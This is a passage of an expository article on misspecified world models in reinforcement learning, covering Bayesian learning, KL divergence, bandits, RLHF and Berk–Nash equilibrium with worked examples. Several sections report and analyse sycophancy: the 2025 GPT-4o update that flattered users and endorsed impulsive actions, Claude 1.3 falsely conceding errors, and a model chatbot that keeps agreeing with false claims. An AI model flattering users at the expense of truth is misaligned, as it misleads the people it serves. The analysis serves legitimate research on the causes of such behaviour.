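# Misspecified world models in reinforcement learning agents

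## Agents, models and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving rewards. Many agents also learn a world model, a description of how their surroundings respond to their actions. The agent's design determines which descriptions are possible, and the agent learns which of them to trust. Sometimes all of the possible descriptions are wrong, in which case statisticians call the set misspecified. In the 1960s, they worked out what a learner ends up believing in this situation. Economists later extended the theory to learners whose own actions affect the data they see, and researchers have only recently applied it to AI systems.

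Suppose a chatbot learns from users who press thumbs up or thumbs down after each reply. When a user states something false, the chatbot can agree or correct them. Its model explains the ratings by a single quantity, how much people like agreement, and assumes that people who like agreement dislike correction to the same degree, and vice versa. The model therefore cannot represent a user who is happy with either reply as long as it is polite, or a user who dislikes both. The chatbot still learns in the sense that every press moves its estimate up or down. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of flattery in language models on an agent of this kind.

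OpenAI has used user ratings to train a deployed model. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them on to impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI named a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one likely contributor. It said that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the tendency in check. The episode is evidence about how ratings can affect a model, but it does not show that GPT-4o had anything inside it like the single "agreement" number that the theory assumes.

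### The reinforcement learning loop

The reinforcement learning loop has the same parts in every application. The agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment returns a consequence, which the agent observes next, and the reward is a number that scores this consequence. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, the two actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. After many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, though nobody told it how rooms warm up. For the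 chatbot, the consequence is either a thumbs-up, with a reward of 1, or a thumbs-down, with a reward of 0.

A thermostat's actions affect the temperature it will face a minute later. In many problems, actions have no such effect on later situations. Researchers call the simplest of these problems bandits, after an old name for slot machines. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and pulling one lever does not affect the others. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives online advertising as an example of a slightly richer version, where the system sees a web page, chooses an advertisement and collects a reward if the visitor clicks. Bandits are useful for studying wrong beliefs because the only thing that changes from one round to the next is what the agent has learned.

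Agents differ in what they store between rounds. A model-based agent estimates how likely each next state and each reward is after each action, then plans which actions should bring the most reward if those estimates are right. A model-based thermostat would learn how fast the room heats and cools, and use that to calculate when to switch. A model-free agent chooses actions without such estimates. It may keep a running score for every action in every state and pick the highest, or it may raise the probability of whichever action has just been rewarded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls this approach direct reinforcement learning. Model-free learning tends to need far more experience, as Murphy notes, which is a drawback where each trial happens in the real world.

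The difference between model-based and model-free agents matters for the study of wrong models because only a model-based agent has, strictly speaking, a description of the world that can be false. Xu and colleagues analyse an agent that first finds the description that best fits its data and then takes the best action according to that description, so they compare it to model-based reinforcement learning. Experiments are needed to determine whether a system with no explicit world model can behave as if it had a wrong one.

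### Hypotheses, evidence and fit

An agent's model class, or hypothesis class, is the set of all descriptions of its environment that it is able to believe. In this theory, a belief is a set of weights, adding up to one, on the members of that class. The weights before any data arrive are the prior, and the weights afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

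Suppose an observer knows that a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and gives each hypothesis a weight of one third. The first toss comes up heads. The observer multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to heads, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A second head changes them to 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. If the coin is fair, the observer now favours the wrong hypothesis, with nearly two thirds of the weight on a coin biased towards heads. More tosses correct this. After 100 tosses with 50 heads and 50 tails, the fair hypothesis is about 1.8 million times as probable as either of the others.

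How fast a rival loses ground depends on how badly it predicts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: zero means that the hypothesis predicts exactly as the truth does, and larger values mean a worse fit. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the formula for a coin. If the true probability of heads is $p$ and the hypothesis puts it at $q$, then

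$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, weighted by the true probability. For a fair coin, the hypothesis $q = 0.6$ has a divergence of 0.02, $q = 0.75$ has 0.14 and $q = 0.9$ has 0.51. A hypothesis that rules out tails has an infinite divergence, because a single tail would refute it.

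The divergence is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which one observation favours the truth over the hypothesis. For the fair coin and the rival at 3/4, it is 0.144 per toss, or 14.4 over a hundred tosses, and $e^{14.4}$ is the 1.8 million from before. Evidence against a badly fitting hypothesis therefore grows exponentially with the number of observations.

KL divergence can change when its two arguments are swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the coin is fair and the hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.51; if the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the hypothesis is that it is fair, the divergence is 0.37. Treating a common outcome as rare adds more to the divergence than treating a rare outcome as common. The "closest" wrong hypothesis therefore depends on this choice of measure, and a person choosing by eye might well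 pick a different one.

### Exploration and exploitation

Unlike someone watching coin tosses, an agent sees data that depend on its beliefs. It chooses actions based on what it currently believes, and it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

A gambler faces two slot machines. Machine A pays out 60% of the time and machine B 40%, but the gambler doesn't know this and starts by treating all payout rates as equally likely. Under that prior, the estimated rate for a machine is its wins plus one, divided by its plays plus two. The gambler tries each machine once. A pays nothing and B pays, so the estimates are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A greedy gambler, who always picks the machine with the higher estimate, now plays B. With more plays, B's estimate falls towards its true rate of 40%, which is still above 1/3. Unless B has an unlucky early run, the gambler never goes back to A,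 the better machine, and A's estimate stays wrong because the gambler gets no new data on it.

The agent can avoid this problem through exploration, which means sometimes trying actions it does not currently think best in order to learn from them. Exploitation means taking the action that currently looks best. In the ε-greedy method, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise exploits. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the one that looks worse gets 5% of the plays, which is enough for the gambler to discover A's true rate and switch. After the switch, the agent keeps playing B 5% of the time unless its designer lowers ε as it learns. With Boltzmann exploration, the agent tries the weaker action more often when the estimates are closer. In Murphy's illustration, it tries the weaker action 12% of the time when the estimated rewards are 4 and 6, and 45% of the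 time when they are 4.9 and 5.1.

The gambler was wrong only because they had too little data. The true payout rates were among those the gambler could believe, and the gambler kept a separate estimate for each machine.

### Training on human feedback, and sycophancy

A language model starts out as a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, and then on examples of instructions with good responses, which teach it to answer questions instead of merely extending them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, comes after that. People judge the model's replies, sometimes by rating a single reply with a thumb or on a scale from one to five, but more commonly by saying which of two replies they prefer. The developers use these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which assigns a score to any reply. The language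 model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the adjusted model and the one they started from, which keeps training from dragging it too far. (The formula is the same as for the coin, but here it compares two versions of a model and not a hypothesis with the truth.)

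In standard RLHF, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the score applies to the reply as a whole. Lambert points out that this makes it a kind of bandit problem, so training a chatbot is more like the gambler's problem than the thermostat's. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward doesn't depend on a rater's preferences.

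The reward model is a learned model of what people like. If its training data favour replies that agree with the user's premise, it can learn that agreement is good. Optimising against it can then strengthen agreement even with false premises (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026).

The result is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants factual questions, then told them the answer seemed wrong and asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, and assistants that could name the right poet when asked often discussed the poem as Plath's. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee,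 Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for agreement where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so confirming a true statement does not count as sycophancy.

How much of this comes from the raters is less clear than it seemed a few years ago. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the better predictors of which reply people preferred, though no single feature changed the odds much and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgments, some newer and some older, and found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference, but not all, came from cases where the user was right. When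 the user made a mistaken moral claim, voters on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating reply by 23 points, while annotators from five countries in another collection slightly favoured the less validating one.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at every checkpoint of three openly documented models, using three tests for each, and found that most of it was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. So thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one cause of sycophancy but probably not the main one, at least in models like these.

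Bhattacharjee and colleagues remark that when users are mostly right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a broad link between agreement and reward. This applies directly to the chatbot with a single scale. The raters may have made no mistakes, and the problem is then in what the model learns from their judgments. A model that cannot represent "agreement when the user is right" separately from "agreement" can hardly avoid learning the broad link.

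The same thing can happen to the observer with the coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the observer's list of hypotheses contains only 1/4 and 3/4. Bayes' rule works as before, and the weights still add up to one after every toss. But a hypothesis that is not on the list has a weight of zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero, so extra tosses cannot add the fair coin to the list. Extra exploration cannot add a missing hypothesis either, for an agent that gathers its own data. This raises the question of what an agent comes to believe, and how it acts, when every hypothesis it can hold is wrong.

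## What it means for an agent's model class to be misspecified

The observer who could only believe in coins with a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of heads had a misspecified model class, because the coin was fair and neither hypothesis was close to 1/2. If the class had instead contained every probability except exactly 1/2, it would still have excluded the truth, but the observer could have believed 0.499 or 0.4999 and predicted the tosses about as well as anyone could. So a class counts as misspecified only if every hypothesis in it differs from the truth by at least some fixed amount.

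### The definition

An agent that acts needs hypotheses about what each action leads to. Let $Q(\cdot \mid a)$ be the true probabilities of the consequences of action $a$. A hypothesis $Q_\theta$ gives its own probabilities for the same consequences, and the parameter $\theta$, which may be one number or several, picks out the hypothesis. Xu and colleagues suggest a practical test. The class is misspecified if, for some action $a$,

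$$\min_{\theta} KL\big(Q(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big) > 0.$$

In words, there is an action whose consequences no hypothesis predicts exactly.

Oddly, this test misses the flattering chatbot that they go on to study. In the chatbot's class, $\theta$ is the probability that a user approves of agreement, and $1-\theta$ is the probability that the user approves of correction. Suppose that users really approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 70% of the time. Then $\theta = 0.6$ predicts the ratings of agreement perfectly and $\theta = 0.3$ predicts the ratings of correction perfectly, so each action passes the test. But no single value of $\theta$ does both. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use a stricter definition, under which a class is correctly specified only if one value of $\theta$ matches the truth for every action. In the same notation,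 the class is misspecified if

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{a} KL\big(Q(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big) > 0.$$

For the chatbot this minimum is about 0.046, which it reaches near $\theta = 0.45$.

Whether a class is misspecified depends on both the class and the world. If users approved of agreement 30% of the time and of correction 70% of the time, $\theta = 0.3$ would be exactly right, and the single scale would do no harm. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a model that is correctly specified even though it gets the mechanism wrong. A government believes that unemployment depends on inflation, but it actually depends only on the part of inflation that the public did not expect. As long as the public's forecast stays fixed, the constant term in the government's equation accounts for the difference, so the government's predictions are exact. In equilibrium, it chooses the same policy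 as a government that understands the mechanism.

### What a class can leave out

The chatbot's class merges two quantities into one, so whatever the chatbot learns about agreement also changes what it believes about correction.

A model class can also lack a variable. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. Both performances are pure luck, but the instructor's model leaves luck out, so the instructor attributes any average change between them to the praise or criticism. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and praised students get worse by the same amount. The instructor concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it.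 In fact, bad luck in the first performance causes both the criticism and the improvement. The instructor could discover that neither praise nor criticism has any effect if the model had one more parameter, for how much of the first performance carries over to the second.

Another kind of misspecified class treats two related things as independent. Suppose half the used cars in a town are bad and half are good. The owner of a bad car will sell for 2,000, and the car is worth 3,000 to a buyer. The owner of a good car wants 6,000, and the car is worth 12,000 to a buyer. The buyer cannot tell them apart beforehand and can offer either 2,000 or 6,000. It knows how many owners accept each price, but assumes that a car's value has nothing to do with the price its owner will take. If it always offers 2,000, it gets only bad cars, so it expects every car to be worth 3,000 and thinks it would lose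 3,000 on each one it bought for 6,000. In fact, offering 6,000 would earn 1,500 on average, while offering 2,000 earns 500. Economists call this mistake selection neglect, and Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter gives the general version.

Causal graphs are a convenient way to write down such assumptions. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, so a missing arrow rules out a direct influence. In the true graph of the car market, arrows run from the condition of the car to both its value and the owner's price. The buyer's graph has nothing connecting the value and the price. In 2014, the economist Ran Spiegler introduced a framework that represents a decision maker's misunderstanding as a wrong causal graph.

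A model class may have the right form but a range of parameter values that excludes the true one. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who knows that sales fall linearly as the price rises. The true line starts at 42 and falls by 4 for each unit of price, but the monopolist considers only lines that start between 33 and 40 and fall by between 3 and 3.5. An overconfident worker is a more extreme case, because the worker is certain of one wrong value. Suppose output is ability plus effort, multiplied by a rate of return that the worker has to learn. The true ability and the true rate are both 1, but the worker is certain that the ability is 2. With an effort of 1, output averages 2, so the worker infers a rate of 2/3.

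The worker is certain about the ability and wrong about the rate, so the mistake appears in a quantity that the worker was free to learn correctly. Similarly, the instructor's mistake about luck appears as a belief about criticism. An omission is therefore hard to find by examining an agent's beliefs one at a time.

### Other reasons an agent can be wrong

An agent with a perfectly good model class can also hold false beliefs or act badly, and the remedies are different.

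An agent whose model class includes the truth may still be wrong because it gave the truth a very low prior or has seen too little data. More data fixes both problems. Suppose the observer adds the fair coin to the list but gives it a prior of one in a million. After about 96 tosses, half of them heads, the fair coin is as probable as the two biased coins together. After 200, it is about three million times as probable. Without the fair coin on the list, those 200 tosses only shift probability back and forth between the two biased coins.

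An agent can also be wrong because it has never tested its beliefs. A gambler who gives up on slot machine A after one bad pull and plays only machine B can be right about B and wrong about A. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's predictions are correct for the actions it takes but may be wrong for the others. Exploring those other actions corrects the errors. Esponda and Pouzo proved that once a correctly specified agent's behaviour has settled, it can be wrong only about actions it doesn't take.

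The car buyer looks just like the gambler as long as it offers only 2,000, because its predictions about the cars it buys are exactly right, but the two differ when the buyer explores. If it offers 6,000 one time in ten, good cars make up one in eleven of its purchases. Its estimate of a car's value rises to about 3,800, so it still expects to lose about 2,200 on each offer of 6,000. If it offered 6,000 every time, it would learn, correctly, that the average car is worth 7,500. It would then conclude that it could get the same cars for 2,000, and go back to the lower price. Whatever mix of the two prices it offers, 6,000 never looks better to it than 2,000.

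A chatbot with a perfect model of its users will still flatter them if they reward flattery, and its designers can fix this by changing what earns approval. Xu and colleagues compare how large that change must be for correctly specified and misspecified chatbots. A correctly specified chatbot chooses correction as soon as correction earns more approval than agreement. With the single scale, this is not enough. In the example where users approve of agreement 60% of the time and correction 70% of the time, a chatbot that has always agreed learns that $\theta = 0.6$, infers that correction would earn approval only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. To rule flattery out, the designers would have to raise approval of correction above 50% and lower approval of agreement below 50%.

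An agent can also make bad decisions because it has limited computing power. A chess program has the exact rules of the game but still makes bad moves because it cannot search every line of play. Faster hardware helps with this problem. But a misspecified agent with faster hardware finds its best-fit hypothesis sooner and plans more thoroughly with it, which may make its decisions worse. The two problems often occur together because designers often choose a small class when a larger one would take too much computation. Extra computing power then helps if they use it to enlarge the class.

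### When an omission matters

Every useful model leaves things out. An omission matters when the model class merges two situations that have different best actions. A chatbot that cannot distinguish users who type in capitals from users who don't will predict some ratings slightly worse, but it should correct a false claim either way. Failing to distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong is more serious, because those situations call for opposite replies. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same principle in state abstraction, where they merge states on purpose to save memory.

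Esponda and Pouzo use income tax to compare a harmful omission with a harmless one. Suppose the tax on an income of $z$ thousand is $0.005z^2$ thousand. A worker who earns 40,000 pays 8,000, an average rate of 20%, but the marginal rate, which applies to the last bit of income, is 40%. Suppose also that the effort of earning $z$ thousand costs the worker the equivalent of $0.0075z^2$ thousand. The worker's best choice is then to earn 40,000, which leaves the equivalent of 20,000 after tax and effort.

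A worker who confuses the average and marginal tax rates works too hard. This worker earns 50,000, pays an average of 25%, and believes the next bit of income will also be taxed at 25%, when the true marginal rate is 50%. A second worker distinguishes the two rates but wrongly believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. At an income of 40,000, this worker estimates the marginal rate from small variations in income and correctly gets 40%. The decision depends only on that rate, so the second worker earns exactly the right amount.

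The second worker's omission is harmless only for this decision. If a job at 80,000 came up, this worker would expect to pay 24,000 in tax but would owe 32,000. An omission that was harmless in training can become harmful when the agent faces a new choice, even though neither the agent nor the tax schedule has changed.

### Agents smaller than their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, argues that a designer cannot in general avoid misspecification by making the model class large enough to contain the truth. A complete description of the world would have to include the agent, and the agent's description of itself would have to be as big as the agent. An ideal Bayesian agent would also need room for every other way the world might be. The assumption that the prior gives the truth at least some weight is called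 realizability, and an agent inside its world cannot take it for granted.

A few laws of physics can describe an enormous world, so the fact that an agent is smaller than its world does not quite prove that its model class is misspecified. But the agent would then have to work out what those laws imply for a world that contains it, which takes far more computation than it has. Demski and Garrabrant also describe someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right, however much paper there is.

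The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose hypotheses cover every environment that a computer program could generate. No computer program could run AIXI, so a world with a second AIXI in it lies outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees that assume realizability do not apply in such a world.

The reply is that a very flexible class comes close enough to the truth, and Demski and Garrabrant themselves give the best argument for it. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior weight on hypothesis $h$. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted average of its hypotheses, so it gives any sequence of data at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that $h$ gives it. The agent's total log loss can therefore exceed that of $h$ by at most $\ln(1/\pi(h))$. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, this bound is 13.8 over all the data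 the agent will ever see. The bound holds for every hypothesis in the class, even if none is true, so if some hypothesis is nearly right, the agent will predict nearly as well as that hypothesis does.

This reply is strong for prediction but weaker for choosing actions. The car buyer's predictions about the cars it bought at 2,000 were perfect, but it was still offering the wrong price. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, and that nobody knows how well it acts otherwise. Without realizability, an agent can also estimate hidden variables badly and may fail to identify what causes what.

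Even an agent with an infinitely rich model class may never learn the truth, however much data it gets, if its prior puts no weight on hypotheses with a small KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo recount a result by the statisticians Diaconis and Freedman, who showed in 1986 that such a prior can still spread its weight close to every possible truth in another sense of "close". A designer who relies on a large class therefore has to check where the prior puts its weight, as well as what the class contains.

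Any agent in the real world probably has a model class that is misspecified in the strict sense. The agent may still make good decisions even if the class is slightly wrong about everything, but a single omission may lead to bad decisions if they depend on what was left out. Some researchers accept that the class will be wrong and look for decision rules that still perform tolerably.

### Networks without an explicit model

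The agents discussed so far all have a list of hypotheses. A chatbot trained with RLHF has a neural network and no such list, so its model class is less obvious. The class could be the set of input–output rules that the network's architecture can express or, more narrowly, the set that training is likely to reach. Xu and colleagues use something like the narrower definition, since they describe the class as capturing an agent's representational limits and its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. It is also unclear whether anything in such a network amounts to a description of the world.

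In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind considered an agent that makes good decisions under many changes to its environment when it is told what has changed. An example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug. Richens and Everitt proved that such an agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal graph of the environment, together with its probabilities. To do this, they mix different changes in varying proportions and find the point where the best decision flips. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more accurate the reconstruction.

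The proof requires that the agent cope with changes to every relevant variable, that the researcher know what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent's decision not affect the environment. The last condition excludes most of reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be dropped. The result also fails in some exceptional environments, but they are so finely tuned that they have probability zero.

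Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allowed actions to affect the environment. Their agent can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. To find out how often turning on the heater warms a cold room, a researcher could set the thermostat an either-or goal: turn the heater on in a cold room 50 times, and have it work either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The thermostat has to commit to one of the two with its first action. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ is around 35, it is acting as if the probability were about 0.7. For a true probability $P$, the error of the estimate is at most

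$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and an optimal agent, the error bound is 0.1. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the bound rises to 0.14. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the goals got longer.

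The 2025 theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules do not change and where every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and see only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that good performance on average is enough. It also shows that when part of the environment is hidden, different mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance alone is not enough to identify the real one. In both DeepMind theorems, the researcher recovers the model by telling the agent which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to work this out from experience, and locates the model in their memory.

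These theorems show that an agent which is good at a wide range of goals has an approximately correct model of whatever those goals depend on. They constrain the rest of its model much less, so a capable agent could still be badly misspecified, although the theorems are sometimes taken to rule this out. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states when none of its goals depends on the difference. The agent's model can also be wrong about rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound above with $n = 51$ is 0.006, six times the probability, so a highly competent agent could be treating the event as impossible.

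An even bigger gap is that the theorem doesn't cover single-step tasks. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which is optimal for immediate outcomes need not have any world model, and that not even part of one can be recovered from its choices. Standard RLHF is a single-step task, so doing well at it is not evidence that a chatbot has a correct model of its users, or any model of them. Training on long tasks comes closer to what the theorem requires.

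Richens and colleagues offer a version of their result for agents whose models may be wrong. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is inaccurate. This gives a definite meaning to the claim that a network behaves as if it had a wrong model, but the result assumes that the network has a model and follows it consistently.

The main difficulty with language models is that a network may represent a distinction without using it. For example, the assistants that went along with a user's misattribution of a poem could name the right poet. If such a system has a restricted model class, the restriction is on what guides its replies rather than on what the network can represent. This omission would be easier to repair than a hypothesis missing from a Bayesian agent's list, because further training could connect the replies to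 something the network already contains.

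## What a misspecified agent comes to believe and do

The simplest learner, like the observer with the coin, only watches, so its beliefs cannot affect its data. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk proved that a Bayesian learner of this kind concentrates its probability on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, even when all of them are false. An agent that acts is harder to analyse, because its beliefs affect its actions and its actions affect which hypothesis fits best.

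### Berk's theorem

Suppose a coin is fair, but the observer thinks it lands heads with probability 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and starts by giving each hypothesis the same weight. The hypotheses' KL divergences from the truth are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so 0.6 is the best fit. As Esponda and Pouzo explain in their 2026 chapter, the observer will become certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

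The proof compares hypotheses in pairs. Under Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses is a sum with one term per toss, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between the two KL divergences. After $t$ tosses, the odds of $\theta_1$ against $\theta_2$ are roughly

$$\frac{\mu_0(\theta_1)}{\mu_0(\theta_2)}\; e^{\,t\,[K(\theta_2)-K(\theta_1)]},$$

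where $\mu_0$ is the prior and $K(\theta)$ is the KL divergence of hypothesis $\theta$ from the truth. The prior contributes a constant factor, which the exponential eventually outgrows. For 0.6 against 0.3 the difference is 0.067 per toss, so after 200 tosses with 100 heads, 0.6 is about 630,000 times as probable as 0.3. If the class has infinitely many hypotheses, the proof also needs the averages to converge for all of them together, and the prior to put some weight around the best fits.

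The observer is now more than 99.999% certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, which is false. It expects about 600 heads in the next 1,000 tosses and will see about 500. Those tosses will make it even more certain, because every other hypothesis on its list predicts them worse. A Bayesian learner's confidence in a hypothesis depends on how much worse the other hypotheses in its class do, so it can be extremely high even when all of them are wrong.

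### When several hypotheses fit equally well

If the list contains only 0.25 and 0.75, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference is a random walk that reaches arbitrarily large values in both directions but keeps returning to zero.

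After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, which makes the odds around $10^{38}$ to one. There is only about a 2% chance that the odds are 9 to one or lower. So the observer is almost always nearly certain of one hypothesis, but it never stops changing its mind. This example also comes from Berk's paper.

Ties work differently when the tied hypotheses make the same predictions, because then no data can favour one over another. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, showed that a learner with a continuous range of hypotheses still ends up choosing between those that are tied. In Jin's example, a worker whose career is not advancing can conclude either that she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or that she has some ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel out.

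Both explanations fit perfectly, but they differ in how many other hypotheses nearly fit. If ability is zero, circumstances can take any value, so the perfect fits form a line. The other explanation requires particular values of both, so it is a single point. After $t$ observations, the still plausible hypotheses form a strip around the line, with a width of about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and a disc around the point, with an area of about $1/t$. The odds in favour of zero ability therefore grow like $\sqrt{t}$, and the worker ends up blaming herself. She would do the same if the other explanation were true, because the data would look the same. This growth is slow, since a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the odds by only about ten. If the explanations differed in KL divergence, the odds would grow exponentially.

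### When actions produce the data

The overconfident worker from earlier was certain that their ability was 2, when it was really 1. Output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by a rate of return whose true value is 1. Suppose the worker now also chooses an effort level $a$, which lowers their payoff by $a^2/2$. The best effort equals the rate of return, so a worker who knew the true rate would choose 1.

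At an effort of 1, the worker infers a rate of 2/3, as before, and therefore cuts effort to 2/3. Output now averages 1.67, when the worker expected 1.78, so the estimate of the rate falls to 0.625 and effort falls again. The process ends at an effort of 0.618. There the worker expects an output of $(2 + 0.618) \times 0.618 = 1.618$, which is exactly what the true process gives on average. (A Bayesian worker would pool the old data with the new, and so would get there more slowly.)

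Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, call this kind of learning self-defeating and identify a broad class of situations in which it leads an overconfident person away from the correct belief and towards worse performance. In one example, a manager must decide how tightly to control a team. A manager who overrates their own methods blames disappointing output on the team and adjusts their control to suit a less productive team than the one they have. In the worker's case, someone who began with exactly the right estimate of the rate of return would still come to believe it was 0.618. The loss is modest, with output minus the cost of effort falling from 1.5 to 1.43.

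Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, found the same pattern in a laboratory. Participants repeatedly guessed a hidden number, and the feedback depended on their guess, the number and how well they had performed relative to others. In an illustration of the task, someone who overrates their performance guesses 0, then −3, −4 and −5, getting further from the truth with each round of feedback. The overconfident participants in the experiment also repeatedly made poor guesses, misread the feedback and became more mistaken about the number.

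### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The worker stops at 0.618 because the effort is optimal given the belief, and the belief is the best fit to the data that this effort produces. In 2016, Esponda and Pouzo turned these two conditions into a general definition. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$. The fit of a hypothesis is its KL divergence for each action, averaged using these shares:

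$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\, KL\big(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

Let $\Theta(\sigma)$ be the set of hypotheses that minimize this average. The behaviour $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action the agent takes is optimal under some single belief that puts all its weight on $\Theta(\sigma)$. With several agents, each needs such a belief about the consequences of its own actions, given what the others do.

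The car buyer is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when it always offers 2,000. Always offering 6,000 is not an equilibrium, because the data from that price would lead the buyer to go back to offering 2,000.

The name combines Berk's with that of John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given correct beliefs, whereas a Berk–Nash equilibrium replaces correct beliefs with best-fitting ones. If the model class contains the truth and the best-fitting hypotheses all agree about every action, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If the class contains the truth but the best-fitting hypotheses disagree about actions the agent doesn't take, it is a self-confirming equilibrium, like that of the gambler who has given up on machine A. Actions the agent never takes have zero weight in the formula, so only the model class, and not the data, restricts what the agent believes about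 them.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that a Berk–Nash equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and consequences are finite and the class of hypotheses meets mild conditions. One condition is that some hypotheses give a positive probability to everything that can happen. In equilibrium, the agent may have to divide its time between several actions.

### Wrong beliefs from a correct model class

The worker's mistake came from certainty about ability, but an agent can make a similar mistake without such certainty. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies an agent that knows outcomes follow a straight line plus noise and has to learn the intercept and slope.

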